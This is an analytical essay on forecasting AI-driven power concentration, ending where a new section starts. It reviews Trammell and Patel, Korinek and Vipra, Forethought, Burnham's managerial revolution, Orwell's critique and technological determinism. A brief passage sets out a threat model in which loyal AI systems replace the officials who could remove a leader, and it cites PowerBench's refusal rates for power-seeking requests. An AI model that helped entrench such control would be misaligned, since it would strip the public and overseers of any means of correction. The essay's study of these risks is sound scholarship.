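# Why plausible structural theories of AI power concentration may still forecast badly

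## What these theories claim and what a forecast needs

A structural theory of power predicts who will hold power from lasting features of an economy, a technology or a system of states, rather than from the choices of particular people. In structural theories of artificial intelligence (AI), the technology changes how people produce, compete or keep control, and power shifts as a result. Many predict power concentration, a rise in the share of economic, political or military control held by a small number of people or organisations. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

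The theories differ mainly in who gains. Some expect a class to gain, such as managers in James Burnham's 1941 theory. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel instead expect the owners of capital to collect nearly all income once machines can fully replace human labour. Others expect firms to gain. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find economies of scale in making large AI models, which requires data, talent and compute (chips and processing time), and argue that these economies may push the market towards concentration. Other theories focus on states. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the country that leads in AI might come to produce more than 99 percent of global output. Some writers don't specify who would win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of problems that very fast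 AI progress could bring, includes the risk of human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence".

### From a tendency to an event

Each of these theories rests on a mechanism, a chain of causes by which one condition produces another. Trammell and Patel argue that in the past, production required both capital and labour. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and each hour of work earned more. This limited the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets, which stayed between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries. Robots that could work without people would remove that limit, and the share would climb towards 100 percent.

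Trammell and Patel then add that they are "making no claims about when AGI will arrive". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Leaving out the timing is reasonable in an essay on growth theory. The essay describes a tendency, which is the direction a cause pushes in if its conditions hold. A forecast is a statement about a future event, with a date and a probability, that someone can later judge true or false. Trammell and Patel never said what 2030 would look like, so no income statistic for that year could refute them.

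Adding a date doesn't fix this. *Dream machine* (2026), a book-length forecast about the creative industries, predicts that by 2031 the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will no longer look as it did in May 2026. The book acknowledges that its timing is uncertain: "The structural argument is clean. The timeline is the thing I cannot pin." But almost any market looks different after five years, so it is hard to say what would make the prediction false. Korinek and Vipra also expect the opposite, because of economies of scale, while *Dream machine* points to rival sources of supply, including government-funded national models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Both forces can be real, but knowing that doesn't tell us which will be stronger in 2031.

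Forethought's argument shows how one sound mechanism can be outweighed by another. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. After AGI, though, output can buy more robots and computers, which produce more output, so the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, the rate is proportional to output. An economy eight times the size of another, roughly the United States compared with the United Kingdom, then grows eight times as fast, and the gap widens until the leader accounts for nearly all output. Diffusion works against this, because lagging countries can copy the leader. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted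 effort to stop the copying, and it is unclear whether any country would make that effort.

Theories about firms also depend on conditions. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a developer that vastly outspends its rivals keeps its lead only on tasks where performance has no ceiling. Where there is a ceiling, cheaper hardware and better algorithms eventually let the rivals reach it. Governments can also interfere. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the US government excluding Anthropic as a vendor while reaching an agreement with OpenAI. It interprets this as a deliberate effort to keep several suppliers available, since a government with only one capable vendor would have no leverage over it. If so, this was a counter-reaction, meaning a response by voters, rivals, firms or governments that weakens the trend a theory describes.

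Uncertainty about timing damages a forecast just as much. Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers now and a tendency towards concentration later. A reader who accepts every step of their argument still cannot tell whether "later" means two years or twenty.

Control can also go to companies nobody had in mind. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. Unaffiliated users and online communities had taken much of their place, and concentration had fallen steeply. In 2025 it began to rise again around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which together accounted for 14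 percent of the most recent year's downloads. Judged by downloads, which are an imperfect measure of use, a 2021 forecast that a few American companies would continue to dominate open models would have been wrong for about three years. It would then have started to be right about concentration, but wrong about which companies led.

That forecaster deserves separate marks for separate things, and so does every theory of this kind. *Direction* is which way power moved. *Timing* is when it moved. *Actor* is who gained it. A theory can do well on one and fail on the others, and its defenders will naturally remember the one. The current examples commit themselves to very different degrees:

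| Theory | Direction | Timing | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | Capital share rises towards 100 percent | No date | Those wealthiest at the transition who save and invest the most, or their heirs |
| Korinek and Vipra | Market for AI models tends to concentrate | After the present competition | Developers that benefit most from scale |
| Forethought | One economy could outgrow all others, if it blocks copying | After AGI, no date | The United States or China, or a bloc around one of them |

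### What detail does to probability

Filling in the empty cells would make these theories more useful, and also less likely to come true. Forethought's argument is a good one to practise on because it states its conditions openly. For one country to outgrow the world, roughly five things must hold:

1. Growth speeds up as an economy gets larger.
2. The country or its trading bloc has more than half of world output.
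3. It accepts a temporary loss of output in order to loosen its ties with everyone else.
4. Its government can hold its own competing companies to a common plan.
5. It keeps its technology from spreading abroad.

Suppose each link has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Forethought.) Most people would call a claim with an 80 percent chance likely. The probability of the whole chain is the product:

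P(all five) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A forecast may also include a date, say 2045, with a probability of 0.5 if the chain holds, and a named winner, say the United States, with a probability of 0.4 if both the chain and the date hold. The probability of the whole forecast is then 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.07, even though each step sounded likely. Each of the five links would need a probability of about 0.87 for the chain alone to reach even odds.

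The story feels more likely than one in fifteen because detail makes a story persuasive. A named country with a motive and a plan is easier to picture than "some economy", and each step seems to explain the next. Psychologists have reproduced this effect in experiments. Yet "A and B" can never be more probable than A. The links in a long argument are also hard to count. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the economist Albrecht (2026) complains of losing track of the parts: how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how investment returns differ, who really pays taxes, and whether countries coordinate.

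One limit of this arithmetic is that links often hold or fail together, so each probability has to be estimated given the links before it. Forethought mentions the possibility of a small group seizing power in the leading country with the explicit aim of outgrowing the world. The coordination and the blocking of exports would then follow almost automatically. Raising the probabilities of those last two links to 0.95 increases the probability of the whole chain from 0.33 to 0.46.

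The other limit is that the multiplication is evidence against a particular story but much weaker evidence against the outcome. If two independent chains, each with a probability of 0.33, lead to the same concentration of power, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.67², or about 0.55. So a forecaster can think that power will probably concentrate somewhere while giving low odds to every published account of where.

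### What anyone can measure

A forecast also needs something to measure. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. No statistical office publishes a measure of that ability. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into economic, epistemic (control over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, which at least helps forecasters avoid measuring one kind and drawing conclusions about another. In practice, four proxies cover most cases.

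Shares of income or revenue, such as the capital share, suit theories about classes and firms. Control of compute suits theories about developers and states. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute, and that Nvidia chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Legal authority is the power to license, forbid or command. It doesn't always match revenue or compute, since officials can decide to end a government's business with a company that has enormous revenue. The last measure is the ability to remove rulers. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, much as chief executives depend on boards. Whether such people can still remove the person at the top is often a better guide to power than financial measures are.

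For markets, the usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms. Take four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies that threshold to every layer of AI production from minerals to models.

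If the leading firm falls to 10 percent and the smallest rises to 40, the HHI is still 3,000 because it sums the same four squares. The market is as concentrated as before, but a different company leads it. The HHI can therefore settle a claim about the direction of concentration, but settling a claim about which company leads requires knowing which company holds each share.

Whether AI looks concentrated can depend on whether we count organisations or countries. Akimitsu reports an index of around 490 for the organisations that produced frontier models (the most capable of their time) in 2025, far below the threshold. Grouped by country, the same kind of count gives about 5,539 for 2026, a provisional figure based on 23 models released by July. Someone with a theory about firms and someone with a theory about states could draw opposite conclusions from this data. The choice of measure matters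 nearly as much. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the top tenth of organisations account for about 80 percent of the strength of business relationships in the network, with a Gini coefficient of 0.835 (0 means perfect equality and 1 maximum inequality). Yet even the most concentrated part, compute and hardware, has an HHI equivalent to only 540, the score of about 18 equal firms. The measures differ because many tiny participants raise the Gini coefficient but barely change the HHI, which depends mostly on the largest participants.

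We can't tell from either number who gives the orders. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since efficient firms can win share from worse ones in a competitive market. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) reviews an index of the smallest fraction of shareholders who together hold a given share of control, including control through chains of companies, but the index doesn't measure how those shareholders divide control among themselves.

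### When concentration becomes extreme

A market with an HHI of 3,000 is a concern for competition law, but the more alarming theories are about a different kind of concentration. The clearest recent definition of it comes from the same essay by Stead and Hobbs, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in June 2026. In their definition, AI enables one actor or a small group to *acquire* power, the actor or group uses that power to severely *disempower* a majority of people, and the result becomes *entrenched*, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

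Keeping the components apart matters because the earlier ones do not imply the later ones. A company that sells something new can gain a great deal of power without taking any from most people. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which cites Stead and Hobbs for its definition of power, uses a similar distinction to test 24 language models. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests for help gaining power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6 percent of requests to take someone else's power for oneself.

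Entrenchment is the most important part of the definition, and the part that structural theories most often skip. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction fail. Stead and Hobbs offer explanations. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials who might otherwise depose a leader. Automation could deprive workers and soldiers of the leverage they have from being needed. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could put the leader beyond the reach of rivals.

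These claims are also the hardest to check. Acquisition shows up in chip sales and revenue within a year or two, whereas "nobody can reverse this" is a claim about every future attempt. A forecaster can test it only one attempt at a time, by naming the attempt in advance (an election, a board vote, a rival's entry into the market) and giving the probability that it fails.

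## Burnham's managerial revolution

James Burnham (1905–1987) taught philosophy at New York University and was a prominent American follower of Leon Trotsky in the later 1930s. He left the Marxist movement in 1940, as German armies overran western Europe. In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) argued that neither capitalists nor workers would rule after capitalism, because power was already passing to the people who organised production. Fortune magazine called it the most debated book of the year so far, according to *James Burnham* (2025), an intellectual biography from Cornell University Press.

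The theory suits a test unusually well. Burnham gave both dates and winners, for classes and for countries, and 85 years have passed since.

### From the factory to the super-state

Burnham (1941) made the argument most compactly in *The Theory of the Managerial Revolutions*, published in the May–June issue of Partisan Review, a New York magazine of the anti-Stalinist left. He began with the common assumption, shared even by people who hated socialism, that capitalism must either continue or give way to socialism. Burnham thought both predictions were false, which was possible because a third kind of society could replace capitalism. Capitalism had produced a decade of mass unemployment and could find no use for its own idle investment funds. Russia had abolished private ownership of industry but had become neither classless nor democratic.

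Burnham defined the ruling class of any society as the people who control the instruments of production (factories, mines, railways) and take the largest rewards from them. Under early capitalism, he argued, those people were the owners, who usually ran their own firms. Production then became too complicated for owners to run themselves. Coordinating thousands of specialised tasks became a separate occupation, while the owners withdrew into finance and later into idleness. He concluded that control had therefore passed to managers in practice, even if not in law.

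Burnham expected managers to secure their position through the state, because the law still protected the owners' property and the owners still took most of the money. Once the state owned the main industries, whoever ran the state would run production, and no individual manager would need to own anything. Administrative boards and bureaus would take over lawmaking from parliaments, and managers and officials would merge into one class within these bodies. Burnham believed that this shift was nearly complete in Washington, where the New Deal, President Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, had created many new agencies.

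Burnham then turned from classes to countries. He argued that modern industry needed planning and trade over larger areas than most nations covered, so a few super-states would replace the many sovereign ones. The location of advanced industry suggested to him that there would be three, centred on north-central Europe, the north-eastern United States, and Japan with the east coast of China. He expected them to fight over the rest of the world without ever conquering one another.

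Burnham's theory is structural because it does not require anyone to plan the outcome. The masses would do the fighting, intellectuals would write the ideologies, and managers would end up in charge whether or not they had set out to be.

Burnham used "manager" more narrowly than many of his later readers have. The article lists "production executives, administrative engineers, supervisory technicians, plant co-ordinators", along with the heads of government bureaus. In the book, Burnham describes four groups at an imaginary car company. Managers organise the materials, machines and workers to produce cars. Finance-executives, often the best-paid officials, set prices and arrange loans so that the company makes a profit. Finance-capitalists, mostly bankers and directors, deal in many companies and may even want this one's profits to fall. Stockholders collect dividends. Burnham counts only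 the people running production as managers, because production cannot happen without them, while details such as the interest rate on the company's loans do not affect how a motor works.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

Burnham wrote the book in 1940 and expected capitalism to disappear within "a couple of decades at most". He thought the transition had started with the First World War and would take about fifty years, perhaps less. The novelist George Orwell collected Burnham's wartime predictions in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* in May 1946, when most of them could be checked against events.

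| Prediction | Written | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism disappears within about twenty years | 1940 | Private owners still held most Western industry in 1960, as they do now |
| Even total war will not end mass unemployment in the United States | 1940 | Unemployment almost vanished during the war |
| The British Empire breaks up | 1940 | It did, mostly between 1947 and the late 1960s |
| Colonies win no more than nominal independence | 1940 | India became independent in 1947 and most other colonies followed |
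| Japan, Germany and the United States form the cores of three super-states | 1940 | The United States and the Soviet Union became the two superpowers |
| Germany keeps its hold on continental Europe | 1940 | Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the Allies divided it |
| Capitalism does not return to Russia | 1940 | It returned in the 1990s |
| Germany defeats Britain before it fights the Soviet Union | 1940–41 | Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, with Britain undefeated |
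| The Soviet Union splits, its west joining Europe and its east joining Asia | 1940–41 | It won the war and lasted until 1991 |
| The Soviet Union helps Japan to avoid total defeat | 1944 | It declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Soviet power spreads across Eurasia | 1944–45 | It took hold of eastern Europe, but not of France, Italy or Turkey |

Burnham's clearest success was predicting the end of the British Empire. He thought that France's surrender in June 1940 had made it inevitable, and Britain did lose the empire within a generation. But he was only half right, because he expected the colonies to fall to the super-states. They became countries instead, so the number of sovereign states rose when his theory required it to fall. He had allowed for independence "in form and title", so a determined defender could still say that India's independence was never real, but the same defence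 would work for almost any country.

Orwell's list of Burnham's predictions is a little harsher than the book. Orwell says Burnham predicted that Germany was bound to win, but the book allows for Hitler's overthrow and adds that this would only change the name and some of the personnel of the European super-state. That allowance doesn't help the prediction much, because Burnham still expected whoever governed Germany to hold Europe together, and in 1945 American and Soviet armies met in the middle of the continent.

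By 1944 the Red Army was advancing, and Burnham reversed his forecasts. That summer, in Partisan Review (1944), he found "omens in the East" of another change in Moscow's policy, which Orwell reports as a predicted Soviet partnership with Japan. The following winter, in *Lenin's Heir* (Partisan Review, 1945), he predicted that the Soviet Union would absorb the Baltic states and eastern Poland, dominate the Balkans, Finland and soon Germany, and influence France, Italy, Turkey and Iran. In the same essay, he credited Stalin with a realistic plan for the "domination of Eurasia".

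Some of this was right. The Baltic states and eastern Poland did become Soviet territory, and communist governments took over most of the Balkans and eastern Germany. The American Spectator's *Remembering the Prophetic Power of James Burnham's 'Lenin's Heir'* praises the essay, with some justification, as one of the earliest public warnings of the Cold War. But Burnham's 1941 theory deserves no credit, because according to it Russia was too weak to survive. Kirk Center's *James Burnham the Partisan Review Years* describes the struggle among super-states as becoming clearer towards the end of the war, but that is true only if one overlooks that the Soviet Union had taken the place of both Germany and Japan.

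Burnham predicted the direction of change better than its timing or who would take power. Western governments did take a larger part in their economies for about three decades after the war, although many later sold off state industries. But the timing was wrong on any reading, and production managers did not take power anywhere. Critics had already told Burnham that even in Soviet Russia, Communist Party chiefs held the real power rather than factory bosses. Orwell called this error secondary, but it seems central to a theory about who will rule.

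### Three routes to one conclusion

These failures matter more because Burnham expected theories to predict events, not just interpret them loosely. His article opens by complaining that nobody had anticipated Stalinism, Nazism, the New Deal or the war. In any field except history, he wrote, people would have concluded that their theories were false or at least inadequate.

Burnham explained Russia, Germany and the United States as cases of one process. In his account, managers everywhere had to break the capitalists at home, bring the masses under control and compete with managers abroad. These tasks had no fixed order, and local leaders and circumstances would shape the pattern. In Russia the capitalists fell first and the workers lost their freedom later, while in Germany the order was roughly reversed. The United States had done little to break the capitalists or control the masses, so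 he counted the New Deal as the same movement "at a more primitive level".

Burnham fitted the behaviour of capitalists to his theory just as easily. American capitalists opposed Roosevelt, and Burnham took this as proof that the New Deal threatened them. He found it ridiculous to think that such shrewd men had misunderstood their own interests. German capitalists had at first put their hopes in Hitler, and Burnham decided that this was an error. He cited the exile of the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen as a sign that they had recognised it.

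A good theory can allow countries to reach the same outcome by different routes. But in 1941 no country had fully reached that outcome, so each route was partly a guess about where the country was heading. Some critics looked for facts that could settle the question. As *James Burnham* recounts, Dwight Macdonald of Partisan Review complained that the book mentions only one actual manager and no managerial party or programme. The Marxist economist Paul Sweezy pointed out that German profits had returned to or passed their pre-Depression level, which is hard to reconcile with a regime that was supposedly eliminating capitalists.

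The clearest case of special treatment is Burnham's handling of the Hitler-Stalin pact of August 1939. Marxists who saw Nazism as capitalism in decay had expected Germany to fight Russia, and Burnham counted the pact as evidence against them. His own theory also predicted a German-Russian war, but only after the British Empire had fallen. Germany invaded Russia before that happened, while the May–June issue was still current.

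By Burnham's own test, the rival theory had now done better. But in a note he added to the book, he called the invasion "a confirmation of the fundamental analysis", because it would join western Russia to the European super-state. He admitted only an error in his "time schedule", which he attributed to giving military matters too little attention. That is a fair explanation of how a structural theory can get a date wrong, but it doesn't explain why bad timing should refute the Marxists' theory and not Burnham's. Yet the same note warns readers not to judge a theory by how easily it can "doctor up" events that have already happened.

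He also set a rule for deciding when the theory had failed. Pointing out difficulties was not enough, and a critic had to show that some rival theory had fewer. This is a sensible way to choose between theories, but a poor guide to how much to believe the winner. Suppose a reader in 1941 gave the managerial revolution a probability of 0.35, the survival of capitalism 0.15 and socialism 0.10. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The managerial theory is then more than twice as probable as either rival, and still more likely to be false than true:

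P(none of the three) = 1 − (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.40

Burnham made no allowance for an outcome other than managerial society, lasting capitalism or socialism, because he treated every serious alternative to his theory as a version of one of the last two. After the Second World War, Western countries kept private ownership and added welfare states, heavier regulation and some nationalised industry. Either this was still capitalism, and the theory that capitalism would last was right, or it was something new, and Burnham's list was incomplete.

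### Orwell's diagnosis

Orwell accepted much of Burnham's theory as a description of the recent past and thought it explained the Soviet Union better than any other theory. But he was puzzled that its predictions had failed wherever anyone could check them, so he dated each one and compared it with the war news. Burnham wrote that Russia was already breaking up at the end of 1941, when German troops stood outside Moscow. Burnham predicted a Soviet partnership with Japan early in 1944, soon after the two countries had concluded a new treaty. He described Soviet power spreading across Eurasia in the winter of 1944, when the Red Army was advancing rapidly and the Western Allies were not.

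Each time, Burnham had predicted that whatever was happening would continue. Orwell blamed the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. He added that people who think this way expect change to be sudden and complete, and forget how much of one period survives into the next, so they get the speed of change wrong even when they are right about its direction. His point about speed applies to structural theories in general.

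A critic had already made a similar complaint in *Beat Me, Daddy* (1945), a reply in Partisan Review to Burnham's essay on Stalin. The critic wrote that because Stalin was now successful, Burnham believed he had always been a great man, and that Burnham would have to reinterpret the past again if the Red Army met a serious setback.

Orwell's diagnosis fits most, but not all, of the dates. Burnham first predicted the break-up of Russia in 1940, when the Soviet Union was annexing the Baltic states and was on good terms with Germany. Extending the Soviet trend would have meant predicting further growth. His prediction did extend the German trend, but it also came from his map of advanced industry, on which Russia had no centre of its own. So the theory produced at least part of the error. Orwell's claim that Burnham worshipped power is a guess about his motives, which the dates can't confirm.

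Orwell also proposed a mechanism that Burnham had missed, arguing that huge mistakes are most likely in countries where public opinion has no power. His example was Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated and the United States was visibly preparing to fight. Burnham had partly accepted this view by 1942, when he wrote his next book, *The Machiavellians*. He conceded there that free speech might have saved Germany from some of its worst strategic errors.

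Orwell's own forecasts also extended the trend of the moment. In 1946, when a Labour government was nationalising British industry and the Soviet Union had just won a war, he described capitalism as "now obviously doomed" and asked only whether oligarchy or true democracy would replace it. A Russian return to capitalism seemed to him more remote than ever, and he thought that even in the United States, faith in free markets might not survive the next great economic crisis.

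He did better on alliances. He wrote that Britain and the United States would probably have to join forces against Russia before long, and in 1949 they did so in NATO. At the end of the essay he predicted that if the Soviet regime continued its policies of the previous fifteen years, the result could only be a war with atomic bombs. In any case, he wrote, the regime will "either democratize itself, or it will perish", because slavery could no longer support a society.

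The atomic war never came. The Soviet Union's contested elections in 1989 and dissolution in 1991 fit the other prediction, but Orwell gave no date, and his two outcomes cover most of what can happen to a dictatorship in the long run. Someone who relied on the forecast in 1950 would have waited four decades for it to come true. Orwell's reason also fits the events poorly. Stalin's successors released most of the labour camp prisoners in the 1950s, and one-party rule then lasted another thirty years.

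### Who controls a large company

How much of Burnham's theory survives depends on whether his predictions count as part of it. Hanania (2024), in *James Burnham Got Almost Everything Wrong*, thinks they do and that anyone who reads past the cover will find one confident mistake after another. The economist Branko Milanovic (2024), in *James Burnham's managerialism eighty years later*, agrees that the predictions were entirely wrong but considers them a rather unimportant part of the book. He thinks the key idea is that state ownership and managers gradually replace private property and capitalists.

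That idea is also a prediction, and Milanovic criticizes it too. He writes that capitalism has been triumphant since 1989. Even in China, where capitalists do not control the state, private firms account for most output, investment and employment. He recommends the book partly as a warning, because a theory that matched the visible events of 1940 so closely was wrong within five years.

What has lasted is an observation that Burnham borrowed. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), had studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking and found that the legal owners often had little say in running them. Each shareholder held too small a stake to matter, so the executives could gather proxy votes and in effect choose the directors who were supposed to supervise them. In Burnham's summary, management controlled 65 percent of these companies,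 with 80 percent of their total assets, in 1929. (The totals include companies that a small group controlled through legal devices such as holding companies.)

Burnham called this a powerful confirmation of his theory, but it supports the theory only partly. By "management", Berle and Means mostly meant the executives in charge of finance and sales, whom Burnham did not count as managers. He also believed that banks and financiers often controlled those executives. The figures therefore show that shareholders lost power, but not that the people who run the factories gained it.

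He went on to argue that the separation of ownership and control could not last, because people who control production soon take the largest rewards as well and so become the real owners. Something like this did happen, but in a way that preserved private property. Large American companies came to pay their chief executives mainly in shares, which made many of these executives rich capitalists. Some founders never gave up control. Mark Zuckerberg holds special shares in Meta that give him a majority of the votes, which makes him much like the owner-managers whom Burnham expected to find only in small businesses. The separation is real in many companies, but it can reverse, and we can't infer from it which class will govern a country.

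### Managers and AI

Some recent writers have revived the thesis in a looser form. *James Burnham's Managerial Elite*, an essay in American Affairs, describes a self-selecting class of credentialed professionals who run companies and government agencies, own little of what they control, and keep their position as long as they can deliver rising consumption. The essay traces their power to the coordination of very large systems, such as mass production and mass armies. It relies more on argument than on data, and its managers include many people Burnham would have left out.

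Milanovic objects to another revival of Burnham's theory, by the essayist N. S. Lyons, who expects the United States to converge on the Chinese model because elites in both countries control what people think. Milanovic replies that Burnham defined a managerial society by who controls production, and that such a society requires the state to own most of the economy, which it does not in the United States.

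In *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, Renn argues that if managers owe their power to coordination, a machine that coordinates could take it away. Before about 1835, he writes, only a handful of organisations employed more than a hundred people. Railways, oil companies and big cities then made managers unavoidable, so critics of managerial rule could never explain how to end it while keeping large organisations. AI might run such organisations without a large and independent managerial class. Uber's drivers already take instructions from an algorithm instead of a boss, and Renn imagines senior leaders using the same method on managers. Chief executives would then gain power over their companies, and a president would gain power over the government because career officials could no longer obstruct his orders.

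Like Burnham, Renn argues that power belongs to the people large organisations cannot do without. But Renn reaches the opposite conclusion about managers, expecting organisations to stop needing them.

Renn's forecast is weaker than Burnham's. He concedes that the details are hazy and claims only that the change looks possible at some point. His possible winners include senior executives, presidents, dictators and an oligarchic class, so almost any concentration of power at the top would fit. Managers may also resist. One reader commented on the essay that managers will be introducing AI, which gives them a chance to design the new arrangements around themselves.

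A testable version of Renn's claim would name an organisation, such as the US federal government, and predict how many managers it will employ in a given year. Similar forecasts about middle managers go back to the 1950s. But a head count alone would not settle the claim, which is about control. The forecast would also have to specify who can overrule the AI system, since a department could lose half its managers while the other half stayed in charge.

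## Technological determinism and predictions about democracy and dictatorship

Burnham reasoned from large-scale industry to who would rule, and Renn reasons in much the same way from AI. Both arguments belong to technological determinism, the family of views that technology shapes society more than the reverse. Its most famous sentence comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist" (English text at the Marxists Internet Archive).

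Marx gives the mechanism in the lines just before it. When people acquire new productive forces, they change how they produce and earn their living, and with that all their social relations. He adds that people make these relations themselves, just as they make linen. The passage is therefore less mechanical than its best-known sentence, but it doesn't explain how a mill could produce a ruling class.

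### Do machines make history?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) tried to supply two explanations missing from the claim that mills produce social classes. The first is why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill, and the second is how a machine affects people's relations with each other.

Heilbroner thought that technology develops in a roughly fixed order. Inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time, and most advances are small steps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. He also believed that many scientists could predict roughly what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years later. He thought the order depends on what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurately made iron cylinders, and James Watt and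 Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Making such engines in quantity required a metalworking industry, and building that industry required capital accumulated over a long time. Heilbroner considered this evidence suggestive rather than proof.

As for the effects, he argued that each technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home, at widely varying hours. Steam-powered factories needed less-skilled workers in one place, on a strict schedule, under managers.

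Heilbroner was much more careful about politics. The Soviet Union had the technical base of old-fashioned capitalism but no capitalists, so technology could not have determined who owned the machines. Heilbroner wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill brings the industrial manager. He meant only that factories need managers, not that managers would rule the country, as Burnham had predicted.

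Heilbroner also accepted that society shapes technology. Some societies invent far more than others, and all of them influence what inventors work on through the rewards they offer. French and English manufacturers each tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not spread because governments and buyers showed little interest. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Heilbroner called his resulting position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

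Heilbroner's own forecasts show where that position works. He could not say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but he was sure that it would bring technicians and bureaucrats. He was right about jobs, which his mechanism covered. At the end of the essay he also wrote that the free play of market forces was declining and that pressure was building towards more deliberate control. His mechanism did not cover markets, and he was wrong about them for at least a generation. About a decade after the essay, American and British governments began to deregulate industries, and Britain went on to sell state companies.

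### Competition and the long run

Historians mostly lost interest in even the soft version of technological determinism. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, which reprints Heilbroner's essay, reports that historians who study where technologies come from generally see them as social products, open to democratic control. The political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in 2015 that critics had come to use "determinism" to dismiss claims that deserve separate treatment.

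Technological determinism can mean that technology develops in its own direction whatever people want (autonomy), or that a technology changes society once people have it (social shaping). Someone can believe one without the other. For example, a city might choose freely between railways and motorways, which would show little autonomy, but that choice could then determine where people live for the next hundred years, which would be strong social shaping.

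Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can each be right under different conditions, above all at different scales. A historian studying one arms workshop will find quarrels, accidents and choices that could have gone the other way, but if the comparison is between continents over a thousand years, firearms spread to almost all of them.

He explains the large-scale pattern by military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete in war and trade, and one that refuses a useful technology becomes weaker or poorer than its neighbours. Eventually it adopts the technology, or a rival conquers or absorbs it. The survivors end up with similar technologies even if nobody wanted that result.

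Japan shows how slowly competition between states can force change. Its rulers cut off most contact with Europe in the 1630s, and Japanese weapons gradually fell behind. This did them little harm until 1853, when American steam warships arrived. Within a few decades Japan had railways, factories and a conscript army. Someone who predicted in 1640 that Japan could not stay out of the competition would have been right about the direction but more than two centuries early.

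A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a society refusing a useful technology has a 1 percent chance each year of giving way, through conquest or imitation. (The figure is only illustrative.)

- Within 10 years: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10
- Within 100 years: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
- Within 300 years: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Under this pressure, a society that refuses the technology is nearly certain to adopt it within three centuries but unlikely to do so in any given decade. If ten societies refuse it, we should expect about one to adopt it in the next ten years, but we don't know which.

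Competition between states also does not fully determine how they are governed. Industrial Japan had a government of oligarchs in the 1880s, party cabinets for much of the 1920s, military domination in the 1930s and an elected government after the Second World War. Rivalry puts a country that can't produce modern weapons at a disadvantage, but if democracies and dictatorships can both produce them, rivalry gives no reason to expect either form of government to disappear.

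Defenders of determinism can also protect it by excluding counterexamples. An essay by criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, describes the temptation to dismiss any society that took an unusual path as not really a technological civilisation. Cahokia, in North America, for example, developed a complex and dominant hierarchy without writing. If such cases don't count, all civilisations follow the standard path by definition. The essay also warns that judging societies by their success in competition introduces survivorship bias, because the losers leave fewer records. Heilbroner had a better reason for setting older cases aside. In a later essay, which criticalmaas quotes, he argued that capitalism creates an "economic force field" that guides invention, so the path of invention is easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. This restriction makes the theory narrower,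 but it at least specifies in advance where the theory applies.

### The internet against dictators

Forecasts about democracy and dictatorship usually concern particular governments over a few years or decades, where the competitive mechanism is weakest. The best-known recent example is the belief that the internet would weaken dictatorships, which was common between about 2000 and 2011.

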